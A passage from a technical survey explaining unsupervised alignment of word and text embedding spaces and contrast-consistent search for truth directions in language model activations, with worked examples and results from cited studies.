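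Patra, Moniz and colleagues (2019), in *Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Semi-supervision in Non-Isometric Embedding Spaces*, measured how well the assumption holds in another way. They approximated the Gromov–Hausdorff distance between the clouds for the 5,000 most frequent words of each language. This is the largest distance from any point to its nearest neighbor in the other cloud, after the best possible rotation or reflection has laid one cloud over the other. The distance from English was 0.17 for French, 0.44 for Russian, 0.50 for Hindi and 0.92 for Korean. The accuracy of Conneau and colleagues' method on these pairs was, in that order, 82.3, 44.0, 34.6 and 5.1 percent. Another method, which used a training dictionary, reached 37.5 percent for Korean, so distance between the languages lowers the best accuracy a method can reach and also makes that accuracy harder to reach without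 a dictionary.

Some errors are closer to ties between matchings that fit equally well. For "aunt", the unsupervised method gave the Russian word for "grandmother", for "comedian" it gave "actor", and for "Uruguay" it gave "Argentina". It had matched the right groups of words but the wrong words within them. Patra and colleagues reproduced this error with artificial data in which two large clusters contained smaller ones. The large clusters differed in density, so the method always aligned them correctly, but it aligned the small ones correctly in only half of the runs. They argue that a few known pairs inside the small clusters would be enough to align them.

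### Are the languages to blame, or the training?

Languages unlike English often have small Wikipedias, so their vectors may fit badly just because they come from too little text. Two years after their first study, Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard (2020) argued in *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?* that this is most of the explanation. They found a correlation of 0.72 between the size of a language's Wikipedia and the accuracy of matching that language with English. When they cut the Spanish Wikipedia down to the size of much smaller ones, Spanish became as hard to align with English as Quechua, an indigenous language of South America.

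They also compared Spanish with Basque, controlling for the amount of text, its topics and the complexity of word forms. Their score averages 1/r over the test words, where r is the rank of the correct translation in the method's list. The controls reduced Spanish's lead over Basque from 0.291 to 0.129, but not all of that reduction is due to data and training, because one control strips words of their endings, which removes a real difference between the languages. These experiments gave the program a starting dictionary, so they concern the shape of the clouds more than the difficulty of the search.

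The earlier study's Finnish result doesn't necessarily contradict this. A corpus of 1.7 billion words, about as large as the English Wikipedia, still gave an accuracy of 0.0, but it came from the web, while the standard English vectors came from Wikipedia. A mismatch in the kind of text makes matching fail even for Spanish, so the Finnish failure may not be due to the language itself.

In *IsoVec*, Marchisio, Verma and colleagues (2022) found that more data can even make matching worse. They matched Bengali, Ukrainian and Tamil with English without a dictionary. When they trained the English vectors on nearly a hundred times as much news text, accuracy fell from 11.9 to 5.9 percent for Bengali, from 4.4 to 0.0 for Ukrainian, and from 2.6 to 0.0 for Tamil. The extra text should have improved the English vectors, but it may also have made their geometry less like the other languages'.

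Their remedy is to make the vectors similar in shape during training. The program minimizes

(1 − β) × (error in predicting nearby words) + β × (difference in shape from the English cloud).

To measure the difference in shape without a dictionary, the paper computes the similarity of every pair among the 2,000 most frequent words in each language. It then sorts each list of similarities, which removes any information about which words they belong to, and checks how well the two lists correlate. When the English vectors came from general web text, ordinary training gave 0.0 percent accuracy for all three languages, while the new training gave 13.5 percent for Bengali, 13.1 for Ukrainian and 6.8 for Tamil. Bengali and Ukrainian matched their results with similar text on both sides, and Tamil exceeded its own. The accuracies are low, but they show that training can restore a usable match without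 any change to the languages.

Marchisio and colleagues also found that three common measures of shape predicted accuracy poorly. In their experiments with known word pairs, training runs whose vectors were more similar in shape by one measure were less accurate for Ukrainian and Tamil, with correlations of −0.54. With all three languages pooled, that measure correlated only weakly with accuracy, at 0.17, and the correlations for the other two had the wrong sign. They suggest that such measures may be informative only when the differences in shape are large. A measure that separates French from Korean may therefore not help in choosing between two training runs for Korean.

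### Finding a better start

Li, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, identified more precisely where the search fails. They studied VecMap, a widely used program that had failed completely on 87 of 210 language pairs in an earlier comparison. VecMap first sorts each word's similarities to all the other words and pairs words whose sorted lists look alike. It then alternates between refining the map and refining the dictionary, as Conneau and colleagues do.

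Li and colleagues replaced the first step with a small dictionary of correct translations. The table shows the percentage of correct translations from English with and without the dictionary, and for their own method, which doesn't use one.

| English to | VecMap alone | VecMap with known pairs | Known pairs needed | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.1 | 37.1 | 150 | 37.3 |
| Japanese | 1.0 | 49.0 | 74 | 48.9 |
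| Vietnamese | 0.7 | 47.1 | 137 | 47.6 |
| Thai | 0.0 | 24.2 | 147 | 21.6 |

The second step works well if it starts from a reasonable dictionary. Li and colleagues corrupted starting dictionaries and found that each language pair has a quality threshold below which the second step fails. VecMap's own first guesses were above the threshold for similar languages but below it for distant ones.

The new method, iterative dimension reduction, makes the first step easier by starting with shorter vectors. It keeps only 50 of the main directions along which the words vary, runs VecMap, and translates the 4,000 most frequent words. Those translations become the starting dictionary for a run with 100 directions, then 200, and finally the full 300. Søgaard and colleagues had found that using vectors with 40 numbers raised the score for Greek from 0.1 to 24.2 percent but lowered the score for Spanish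 from 81.9 to 50.3 percent. The new method avoids that loss by returning to the full vectors.

The method also drops the strongest direction whenever it shortens the vectors. In the Japanese vectors, this direction accounted for 97 percent of the variation, so almost every word pointed the same way and the average cosine between two words was 0.99. Removing it lowered the average to 0.03. Matching still failed for Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese without this step, and for Vietnamese and Thai without the gradual increase in vector length.

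The four languages scored between 13.6 and 55.5 percent across both directions of translation. When translating from English, the results are close to those with known pairs, so the new method largely solves the search problem for these languages. Thai is still harder than Spanish, which scored 82.4 percent, and a better search alone may not close that gap.

### Translating between text encoders

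More recent work applies the same idea to text encoders, networks that turn a sentence or passage into one vector. Two encoders can give the same sentence completely different vectors. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that independently trained models converge on the same pattern of similarities between inputs. If so, it should be possible to translate one encoder's vectors into another's without any text that both have processed.

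*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with a method called vec2vec. For each encoder, one small network carries its vectors into a common space and another carries them back out. Discriminators push the translated vectors to be distributed like real ones, both in the common space and in the target space. Training also penalizes changes to a vector on a round trip and changes to the similarities between texts under translation. In one test, removing either penalty reduced accuracy from 91 percent to zero. The round-trip penalty matters because these networks, unlike an orthogonal map, can lose information.

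Jha and colleagues trained on two separate sets of a million passages from a collection of search questions and Wikipedia answers. They counted a translation as correct if it was closer to the target encoder's vector for the same text than to its vectors for 8,191 other texts. Between encoders built on different underlying networks, 82 to 100 percent of translations were correct. Between encoders built on the same network, at least 99 percent were correct, but there the untranslated vectors did about equally well.

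The translators worked well on tweets in most cases but not on medical records, where accuracy between encoders with different underlying networks ranged from 1 to 60 percent. Translations to or from CLIP, an encoder trained partly on images, were between 0 and 72 percent accurate. Training was also unreliable when the underlying networks differed. Only 3 of 15 random starts reached 80 percent accuracy within the allotted time, compared with 14 of 15 when the encoders shared a network.

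*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) showed that a much simpler method can avoid most of this instability. The method sorts each encoder's vectors into 20 clusters and looks for the pairing of clusters that best preserves the similarities between them. Because any one pairing may be wrong, it repeats this 30 times. It then describes every text by its similarity to all the cluster centers, which makes texts from the two encoders roughly comparable. It provisionally pairs each text from the first encoder with the average vector of the 50 most similar texts from the second. Finally, it fits an orthogonal map to these pairs and refines it repeatedly.

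Dar's method was 96 to 100 percent accurate on the same pairs of encoders, with very little variation between runs. It used about 26,000 texts per encoder and took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec needed between one and seven days on a graphics processor. For one pair of encoders, the method often settled on a worse solution until Dar increased the number of clusters to 30. Even then it occasionally failed, with accuracy near 90 percent. Most of vec2vec's failed runs were probably failures of search, since a different search succeeds so consistently on the same encoders.

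The conditions were favorable, however, because both sets of texts came from the same mostly English collection and so covered similar subjects, as the English and Spanish Wikipedias do. Dar's results therefore don't show that the method would work on medical records or with encoders trained on different languages.

### When the wrong map fits almost as well

A better search cannot help if two maps fit equally well, as when three words are all the same distance apart. For methods that match two sets of items by comparing distances, *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry* (2026) proposes measuring how close a set is to such a tie by finding the smallest mismatch in distances that results from renaming at least half the items.

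*Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (Syrota, Lopez I Serrano et al., 2026) gives an exact condition for matching two models of the same data. It assumes that each model gives different inputs different vectors, and that the distances between inputs are the same in both models. Under these assumptions, the correct map is the only one that preserves distances and frequencies if and only if the data have no symmetry, meaning no rearrangement that leaves both unchanged. Exact symmetries are rare, because an arbitrarily small bump in the distribution can break one. Near-symmetries are a bigger problem in practice.

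Photographs of faces have such a near-symmetry, since a mirror image of a face looks like another ordinary photograph. Syrota and colleagues aligned pairs of image models trained on the same collection of celebrity photographs, and their method succeeded in 28 of 35 attempts. In each of the seven failures, the map sent 87 to 99 percent of faces to their mirror images and at most 11 percent to the correct face. Solving a simpler matching problem first gave the method a better starting point and helped a little, since a variant that skipped this step and compared only pairwise distances failed ten times. But the correct and mirrored maps fit almost equally well, so small differences in the samples or the search can determine which one the method finds.

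In the same study, the assumption that a rotation could match the vectors well was clearly false for two models of clothing images. The models arranged their vectors so differently that even a rotation fitted to the correct pairs found the right image only 7 percent of the time. Syrota and colleagues instead measured the distance between two vectors by how much the decoded images change along a path between them, which is nearly the same in both models. With this distance and a more flexible map, their method found the right image 87 percent of the time without any pairs.

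### What a shared representation leaves open

Even if two models converge, each direction in their vectors may not have a fixed meaning. In October 2026, Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun published a proof that certain encoders converge up to a rotation. These encoders, called joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), learn to give similar vectors to different views of the same thing, while a second requirement keeps the vectors spread out. Xin Li's *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (November 2026) examined what such training can determine.

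Suppose an encoder has two coordinates, and the two most predictable features of the weather are temperature t and humidity h, scaled to the same spread and uncorrelated. One encoder could store t and h, while another could store (t + h)/√2 and (t − h)/√2, which is the same information rotated by 45 degrees. Both encoders score equally well in training, so training determines the subspace of all combinations of t and h, but not which directions serve as coordinates.

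Xin Li proves that this holds for an encoder with any number k of coordinates, provided that the k-th most predictable feature is strictly more predictable than the next. Without that gap, training may not determine even the subspace. If every view fully reveals the state of the world, all features of that state are perfectly predictable, so training does not favor any of them. With 60 possible states and eight coordinates, two perfectly trained encoders might have no direction in common. The proof's assumption that the solution is unique up to rotation therefore fails in this idealized case. Real views such as image captions omit information, so the experiments that motivated the proof fall outside both this case and the theorem.

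Known pairs can fix the rotation between two encoders. If each encoder has k coordinates and there is no noise, k independent pairs are enough. With only r independent pairs, (k − r)(k − r − 1)/2 quantities remain undetermined. For 300 coordinates, 100 pairs reduce the number of undetermined quantities from 44,850 to 19,900, and 299 pairs leave only a possible reflection.

Without pairs, a matching method can use only the distribution of the vectors. In a small simulation, Xin Li matched the coordinates when each had a differently shaped distribution, but did no better than chance when the shapes were the same. Syrota and colleagues point out that some common training methods push vectors toward a perfectly round distribution, which would erase the information needed for matching. The successes of vec2vec and mini-vec2vec suggest that real text encoders produce distributions uneven enough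 to match.

Matching the two encoders still doesn't reveal what any direction means. Even when distinctive shapes identify each coordinate, they may not determine its sign, so "hot" and "cold" could be at either end of the temperature coordinate. Determining the sign requires outside information, such as the actual temperature for one of the inputs.

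## How does contrast-consistent search work, and what did it find?

Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks in a single language model's activations for a direction with true statements on one side and false ones on the other. Instead of labels, it uses the rule that a statement and its negation belong on opposite sides.

### From a question to a pair of activations

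Contrast-consistent search (CCS) turns each yes-no question into a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in the answer. For "Are cats mammals?", the text x⁺ is the question followed by "Yes", and x⁻ is the question followed by "No", so exactly one of them is true. Other answers also work if they exclude each other, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review. CCS runs both texts through the language model, whose weights it never changes, and records the activations at the end of each text, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻).

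The two sets of activations differ in two ways, because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one is true and the other false. The difference in wording is a trap. A probe that responds only to the last word would rate every "Yes" text as true and every "No" text as false. It would never contradict itself, and it would answer "Yes" to every question. Burns and colleagues therefore normalize the two halves separately. They compute the average activations μ⁺ of all the "Yes" texts and μ⁻ of all the "No" texts, and subtract each from its own half:

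φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻.

Suppose each text had only two activations. The first is 5 after "Yes" and −5 after "No", and the second is 1 for a true text and −1 for a false one. If the correct answer to half of the questions is "Yes", the "Yes" texts average 5 on the first activation and 0 on the second, while the "No" texts average −5 and 0. Subtracting each group's averages from its own texts sets the first activation to 0 for every text and leaves the second unchanged, so the two texts in a pair then differ only in whether they are true.

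This works only if the answers are balanced, and making sure of that requires labels. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* points out that if every answer is "Yes", all the "Yes" texts are true, and subtracting their average removes truth along with the wording. In the two-number example, the true and false halves of a pair start out 2 apart on the truth number. If 75 percent of the answers are "Yes", normalization shrinks that gap to 1 for the questions whose answer is "Yes". At 99 percent it shrinks to 0.04, which a little noise could reverse. In experiments, performance dropped considerably once the answers were split 20 to 80 on IMDB film reviews and 10 to 90 on RTE, a test of whether one text implies another.

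### The loss, calculated by hand

The probe adds a constant b to a weighted sum of the normalized activations, and the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the total into a number between 0 and 1:

p(x) = σ(θᵀφ̃(x) + b).

CCS treats this number as the probability that the text is true. The weights θ start at random, and training adjusts θ and b to reduce the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

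L_consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

L_confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 achieves this without distinguishing anything, so the confidence loss penalizes pairs in which neither probability is close to zero. To answer a question, CCS averages the evidence from both halves,

p̃ = ½[p(x⁺) + 1 − p(x⁻)],

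and predicts "Yes" if the result is above 0.5. The table works this out for one question whose answer is "Yes".

| Probe | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total | p̃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Reversed | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Always 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
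| Inconsistent, both true | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 | 0.5 |
| Inconsistent, both false | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.5 |

The good probe and the reversed one have the same loss, so CCS has a sign ambiguity. The last row shows that the confidence loss isn't enough by itself, because a probe that rates everything as false would score almost perfectly on it.

Burns and colleagues trained each probe ten times from different random starts and kept the run with the lowest loss, a choice that needs no labels.

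### The results from 2022

The experiments used six models of the time and ten datasets, which included product and film reviews, news topics, story endings and common-sense questions. Most datasets contributed 1,000 examples, 60 percent of them for training, and each question appeared in about nine phrasings. The main comparison was zero-shot prompting, or asking the model directly without examples. Burns and colleagues calibrated these answers by moving the cutoff until half of them came out each way, which raised accuracy by about five points. They also trained an ordinary probe with labels to show how much information the activations contained.

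The table shows accuracy in percent. It leaves out the sixth model, T0, because T0 had already been trained on nine of the ten datasets. Burns and colleagues leave T0 out of their averages for the same reason.

| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Principal component | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 65.7 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 78.1 |
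| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 89.8 |
| Average | 67.2 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 83.7 |

CCS beat calibrated zero-shot prompting by four points on average, but T5 accounted for more than 60 percent of the total gain, and the average gain over the other four models was less than two points. CCS was also less sensitive to the phrasing of the question, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points compared with 6.1. The labeled probe scored 12.5 points higher than CCS, so the activations contained a good deal of information that CCS missed.

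CCS is meant to recover what a model encodes even when its outputs are wrong. To test this, Burns and colleagues put a series of absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. They expected the model to imitate these and answer wrongly. UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 percent.

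This result comes from one model. The prefix had little effect on most of the others, and it raised GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy from 56.0 to 59.2 percent. Burns and colleagues also found that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the prefix may have lowered accuracy because it was unusual rather than because it was false. The result also depends on which activations the probe uses. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which produces the answer. The prefix did not substantially lower CCS's accuracy on the encoder's activations, but it lowered accuracy on the decoder's from 81.0 to 73.5 percent.

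A test on DeBERTa gives better evidence that CCS does more than copy a model's outputs. Burns and colleagues used a version of the model whose outputs are not designed to answer questions, and they put the proposed answer in the middle of the text, where the final output contains little information about it. On Amazon reviews, CCS reached 93.7 percent accuracy, compared with 71.6 percent for answers derived from the outputs.

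Probes also transferred between tasks. Training on Amazon reviews alone gave an average accuracy of 71.8 percent, slightly better than training separately on each dataset, so CCS must find something that the datasets share. CCS sometimes did well after training on a single contrast pair, although results then varied widely between datasets.

### How much do the losses contribute?

If one pair can be enough to find the direction, a simpler method might find it too. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Burns and colleagues applied it to the differences φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻) and classified each question by which side of zero its difference fell on along that direction. PCA uses neither of CCS's losses, but it averaged 70.1 percent accuracy, about 98 percent of CCS's accuracy. Another method, which looks for a direction along which the differences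 form two tight clusters, averaged 70.2 percent.

Most of the performance therefore comes from the contrast pairs. The two texts in a pair are almost identical, and normalization removes the average effect of the one word that differs. Truth is often the largest difference that remains, so a method that looks for the largest difference will often find it.

PCA on contrast pairs also rewards negation consistency without an explicit loss for it, as the research group EleutherAI notes. Let s⁺ and s⁻ be the positions of the two halves of a pair along some direction. Normalization makes each half average zero, so the variance of the difference is the average of

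(s⁺ − s⁻)² = (s⁺)² + (s⁻)² − 2s⁺s⁻.

The squares are large when both halves are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the total when the halves are on opposite sides of zero, which corresponds to consistency. Positions of 2 and −2 contribute 4 + 4 + 8 = 16, while positions of 2 and 2 contribute 4 + 4 − 8 = 0. In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues also found that a different loss can produce a probe with weights very similar to those of CCS.

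### Random probes and many good directions

Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, compared CCS with untrained probes that had random weights. On some easy datasets, the random probes averaged about 75 percent accuracy. They can average above 50 percent because the evaluation chooses the better of the two signs for each probe. Without that choice, they would average exactly 50 percent, since every probe is as likely as its reverse. But coin flips on 400 test questions would average only about 52 percent with the better sign, so the rest must come from the activations, where many directions carry information about the answer.

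Roger concluded that researchers should compare CCS's accuracy with that of random probes rather than with 50 percent. In an online reply, Burns agreed but doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets. He added that improving accuracy from 75 to 95 percent still cuts errors to a fifth.

Roger also measured the CCS loss on new questions. It was sometimes higher than 0.2, the loss of a probe that always outputs 0.4. The trained probes often rated both halves of a pair as true or both as false, but they still answered correctly when the true half scored higher. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a probe obeys the negation rule on questions outside its training data. Burns considered accuracy more important than the loss, and pointed out that an unsupervised method can be trained on the questions of interest.

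To test whether CCS had found the only good direction, Roger ran it repeatedly, requiring each new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, the first probe reached 92 percent and the second reached 91 percent.

These directions could represent 20 different features, or they could all reflect the same one. If every true statement were at (1, 1, 1) and every false one at (−1, −1, −1), each of the three coordinates would separate them perfectly and in the same way, even though the axes are at right angles. Burns favored the single-feature explanation. Roger found that removing one direction, from the average false activation to the average true one, reduced the accuracy of both CCS and labeled probes to about 50 percent. Burns took this as a sign that there is effectively only one truth-like feature. But a commenter showed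 that removing this direction has the same effect on artificial data with two separate predictive features, so the experiment doesn't settle the question. Burns suggested checking whether the 20 probes divide the questions into roughly the same two groups.

### Why confidence matters more than consistency

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed one loss at a time to see what each contributes. They used Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model from Meta, and five datasets on which CCS works well. Average accuracy was between 81 and 100 percent with the confidence loss alone, and between 60 and 70 percent with the consistency loss alone.

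Burns and colleagues added the confidence loss to rule out probes that always output 0.5. Schouten and Bloem tried ruling these out in other ways, by fixing the length of the weight vector and removing directions in which the training data don't vary. With these changes but no confidence loss, accuracy was still between 58 and 77 percent, so the loss must have another function.

This happens because a probe can achieve a low consistency loss along a direction where very little varies. Suppose one direction gives both halves of a pair a score of 0.01, so it fails to separate them. The sigmoid turns both scores into about 0.5025, and these add up to almost 1, so the consistency loss is only 0.000025. Another direction separates the halves clearly, with scores of 2 and −1.8. Its probabilities are about 0.881 and 0.142, and its consistency loss is 0.0005, about 20 times as high.

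The confidence loss counteracts this by pulling the probe toward directions along which the activations vary a lot. On film reviews, probes trained with this loss alone had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the first principal component of the activations. This pull helps when truth is among the strongest patterns in the activations, but Schouten and Bloem point out that it remains when truth is weaker. CCS's success therefore depends on how salient truth is, meaning how strongly it shows compared with other features.

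They suggest measuring consistency relative to the size of the scores. In the example, the scores of the first direction add up to 0.02, which is twice the size of either score. Those of the second add up to 0.2, which is only about a tenth of either. One version of their method looks for the direction, among all those of length 1, that minimizes

Σ(s⁺ + s⁻)² − Σ[(s⁺)² + (s⁻)²] = 2 Σ s⁺s⁻,

where each sum runs over all pairs. The result is lowest when the two halves have large scores with opposite signs. This is the consistency part of the PCA formula without the squares that reward variance alone. If the rows of X⁺ and X⁻ are the normalized activations of the "Yes" and "No" texts, the solution is the eigenvector of

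X⁺ᵀX⁻ + X⁻ᵀX⁺

with the most negative eigenvalue. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches or reverses without otherwise turning it, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. A computer can solve this problem directly, so the answer doesn't depend on a random start. A second version divides the first sum by the second instead of subtracting it.

The table compares the subtracting version with CCS, using activations at the answer. The CCS figures are averages over 30 random starts, with the standard deviation in percentage points.

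| Dataset | CCS accuracy (%) | Standard deviation | Eigenvalue method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 0 | 98 |
| Locations of cities | 99 | 0 | 99 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 0 | 94 |
| IMDB reviews | 87 | 0 | 87 |
| EntailmentBank | 79 | 10 | 84 |
| SNLI | 71 | 14 | 82 |
| COPA | 59 | 6 | 53 |
| RTE | 54 | 6 | 50 |

CCS and the eigenvalue method are almost equally accurate where CCS is reliable. When CCS is unreliable, the eigenvalue method still gives one stable answer, though not always a good one. On SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, CCS's accuracy ranged from 49 to 90 percent depending only on the random start.

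With activations taken at the period after the answer, PCA's accuracy fell to 51 percent on cities, 53 percent on Amazon reviews and 56 percent on comparisons, while the eigenvalue method reached between 93 and 99 percent. The activations still contained the information, but the first principal component captured a stronger pattern. The second component was 97 percent accurate on cities and 92 percent on Amazon reviews, and the fourth was 94 percent accurate on comparisons. Contrast pairs are therefore enough for PCA only when truth is the largest difference between their halves, and otherwise the choice of criterion matters.

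The eigenvalues can also show, without any labels, when CCS may be unreliable. On Amazon reviews, one eigenvalue clearly stood out, which suggests that the pairs isolate a single feature. The eigenvalues were closer together on the datasets where CCS was unreliable.

Two directions stood out on COPA, a dataset that asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event. The strongest separated unpleasant answers from pleasant ones. For example, one question gives the event "The host served dinner to his guests" and asks whether the guests went hungry or were gracious. The second direction predicted the correct answer 70 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the best CCS run. Schouten and Bloem could identify the two candidates from the eigenvalues, but they had to read the examples to find out what the first one meant.

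### Where human knowledge enters

CCS trains its probe without labels, but the experiments still relied on human knowledge. Someone must write pairs in which exactly one half is true. For ordinary yes-no questions, this doesn't require knowing the answer. But for the two topic datasets, Burns and colleagues needed labels to offer a choice between the correct topic and a random wrong one. They also used labels to balance the answers.

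Some of the models had learned from human labels too. RoBERTa and DeBERTa had extra training on labeled examples of whether one text implies another, and UnifiedQA had trained on question-answering data that included one of the ten test datasets. Canavan and colleagues also used labels to choose which layer's activations to use, picking the layer where CCS performed best on a set of math problems.

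The last use of labels is to decide which side of the probe counts as true. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, proves that a method similar to PCA on contrast pairs can find the axis without labels, but only up to its sign. For pair i, let hᴬ and hᴮ be the activations for the two statements, and let sᵢ be 1 if A is true and −1 if B is true. The difference between the true and the false statement is then

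dᵢ = sᵢ(hᴬ − hᴮ).

The main axis depends only on the sum of the products dᵢdᵢᵀ. Each product contains the label sᵢ twice, and sᵢ² is always 1, so the labels cancel. Reversing the labels of any pairs would therefore leave the axis unchanged, so the axis doesn't determine which of its ends is the true one.

Writing Vicidomini's pairs, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", still took knowledge. On 45 pairs of common facts, an axis in a small language model ranked a random true statement above a random false one 93.8 percent of the time, after labels were used to choose which end of the axis meant true. A probe trained with labels did so 98.9 percent of the time.

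Choosing the sign correctly once may not be enough, because the direction can reverse in a different setting. When Vicidomini fitted an axis to affirmative statements, the axis ranked true ones above false ones 98.1 percent of the time. On statements containing a negation, it did so only 7.9 percent of the time.

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found a similar problem with CCS on Google's Gemma 3. In 70 of 100 training runs, the probe was at least 90 percent accurate on general factual questions. When the same kind of question followed a long conversation, these probes often did worse than chance. An evaluation that chooses the better sign separately for each test set would hide such a reversal, because it counts a probe that is wrong 90 percent of the time as 90 percent accurate.

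Burns and colleagues proposed a conjunction method that would set the sign without labels. It takes two statements from opposite groups and checks where a probe puts "both are true." In *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang similarly used conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised.

The method requires a probe that also works on compound statements. *CCS on compound sentences* tested whether CCS probes do, using Llama 3 70B and questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. CCS was about 76 percent accurate on simple answers and 75 percent on conjunctions, but only 60 percent on statements that at least one of two answers is correct, where random probes scored 55 percent.

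If a probe judges each suitable conjunction correctly 75 percent of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 21 conjunctions will give the right sign more than 99 percent of the time. But the random probes' above-chance scores suggest that the researchers used labels to choose signs. If they chose signs separately for simple and compound sentences, the results don't show that the same side means "true" for both, which the conjunction method requires.

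Normalizing the conjunctions as a separate batch would also remove the signal, as it does with any one-sided dataset, because all the conjunctions in this test have the answer "No". Adding an equal number of questions about whether at least one of the statements is true, all with the answer "Yes", would restore the balance.

Even a reliable conjunction test would determine only the probe's sign. Aristotle's opinions follow the rules for both conjunction and negation, so if the probe had found his opinions instead of the truth, the test would correctly identify the statements he considers false.

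## Why does negation consistency not single out truth?

The CCS losses depend only on whether a probe gives the two halves of each contrast pair confident, opposite answers. True answers meet this condition, but so does every other way of answering "Yes" or "No". Farquhar and colleagues prove this in two theorems, and their experiments show that CCS and similar methods can find features other than truth in real language models.

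### Sixteen perfect probes for four questions

Let h be any rule that gives each question q a 1 or a 0. For example, h could be 1 for questions about animals and 0 for all others. The first theorem concerns the probe that outputs

p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q).

Substituting these outputs into the two losses gives

L_consistency = [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = 0

L_confidence = min{h(q), 1 − h(q)}² = 0.

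The second line holds because either h(q) or 1 − h(q) is always 0. Neither loss can be negative, so no probe can do better. The probe's averaged answer is

p̃ = ½[h(q) + 1 − (1 − h(q))] = h(q),

so it answers "Yes" to every question about an animal and "No" to everything else. The table compares it with a perfect truth probe. Each pair of numbers gives the outputs for the "Yes" text and the "No" text.

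| Question | Correct answer | Truth probe | Animal probe | Animal probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Yes |
| Can penguins fly? | No | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | Yes |
| Is gold a metal? | Yes | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | No |
| Is Rome in France? | No | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | No |

Both probes have zero loss on every question, although the animal probe gets two of the four wrong. For the loss to be zero, one output in each pair must be 0 and the other must be 1. This leaves two options per question and 2⁴ = 16 zero-loss probes, one for every possible set of answers. One gets all four answers right, one gets all four wrong, and six get exactly two right. A real probe's sigmoid outputs never reach 0 or 1, but they can come close enough to make the loss as small as we like.

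### Changing the answers without changing the loss

The second theorem covers imperfect probes. Let p be any probe and g any list of answers we want it to give. Where p already gives the answer in g, we keep its outputs. Where it gives the opposite answer, we replace each of its two outputs, p⁺ and p⁻, with one minus that output.

The consistency loss is the square of p⁺ + p⁻ − 1. After the replacement, this quantity becomes

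(1 − p⁺) + (1 − p⁻) − 1 = −(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1),

which has the same square. For the confidence loss, Farquhar and colleagues use a symmetric version,

min{p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻}²,

because the original only rewards outputs near 0 and ignores those near 1. The replacement exchanges p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻, so the smallest of the four numbers stays the same. The averaged answer becomes

½[(1 − p⁺) + 1 − (1 − p⁻)] = 1 − p̃,

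which reverses the prediction. The new probe therefore gives exactly the answers in g, at the same loss as before.

For example, subtracting each output from 1 turns 0.9 and 0.2 into 0.1 and 0.8. The symmetric loss is 0.02 in both cases, but the averaged answer falls from 0.85 to 0.15. The reversal doesn't depend on the symmetric loss, because swapping the two outputs also reverses the answer and leaves the original losses unchanged.

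This symmetry is much larger than the sign ambiguity, which reverses all the answers together. Here we can reverse any subset of them, because the loss for each pair depends only on that pair. The question about cats is connected to the one about gold only because CCS uses the same weights for every question, not through the losses.

### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems assume that we can choose a probe's outputs freely. CCS searches only among linear probes, which can detect a feature only if the activations encode it linearly. This restricts the search little when there are more activations than training texts, because a linear probe can then usually fit almost any set of answers to those texts. But a probe that fits arbitrary answers won't generalize to new questions, whereas Burns and colleagues found that their probes often did.

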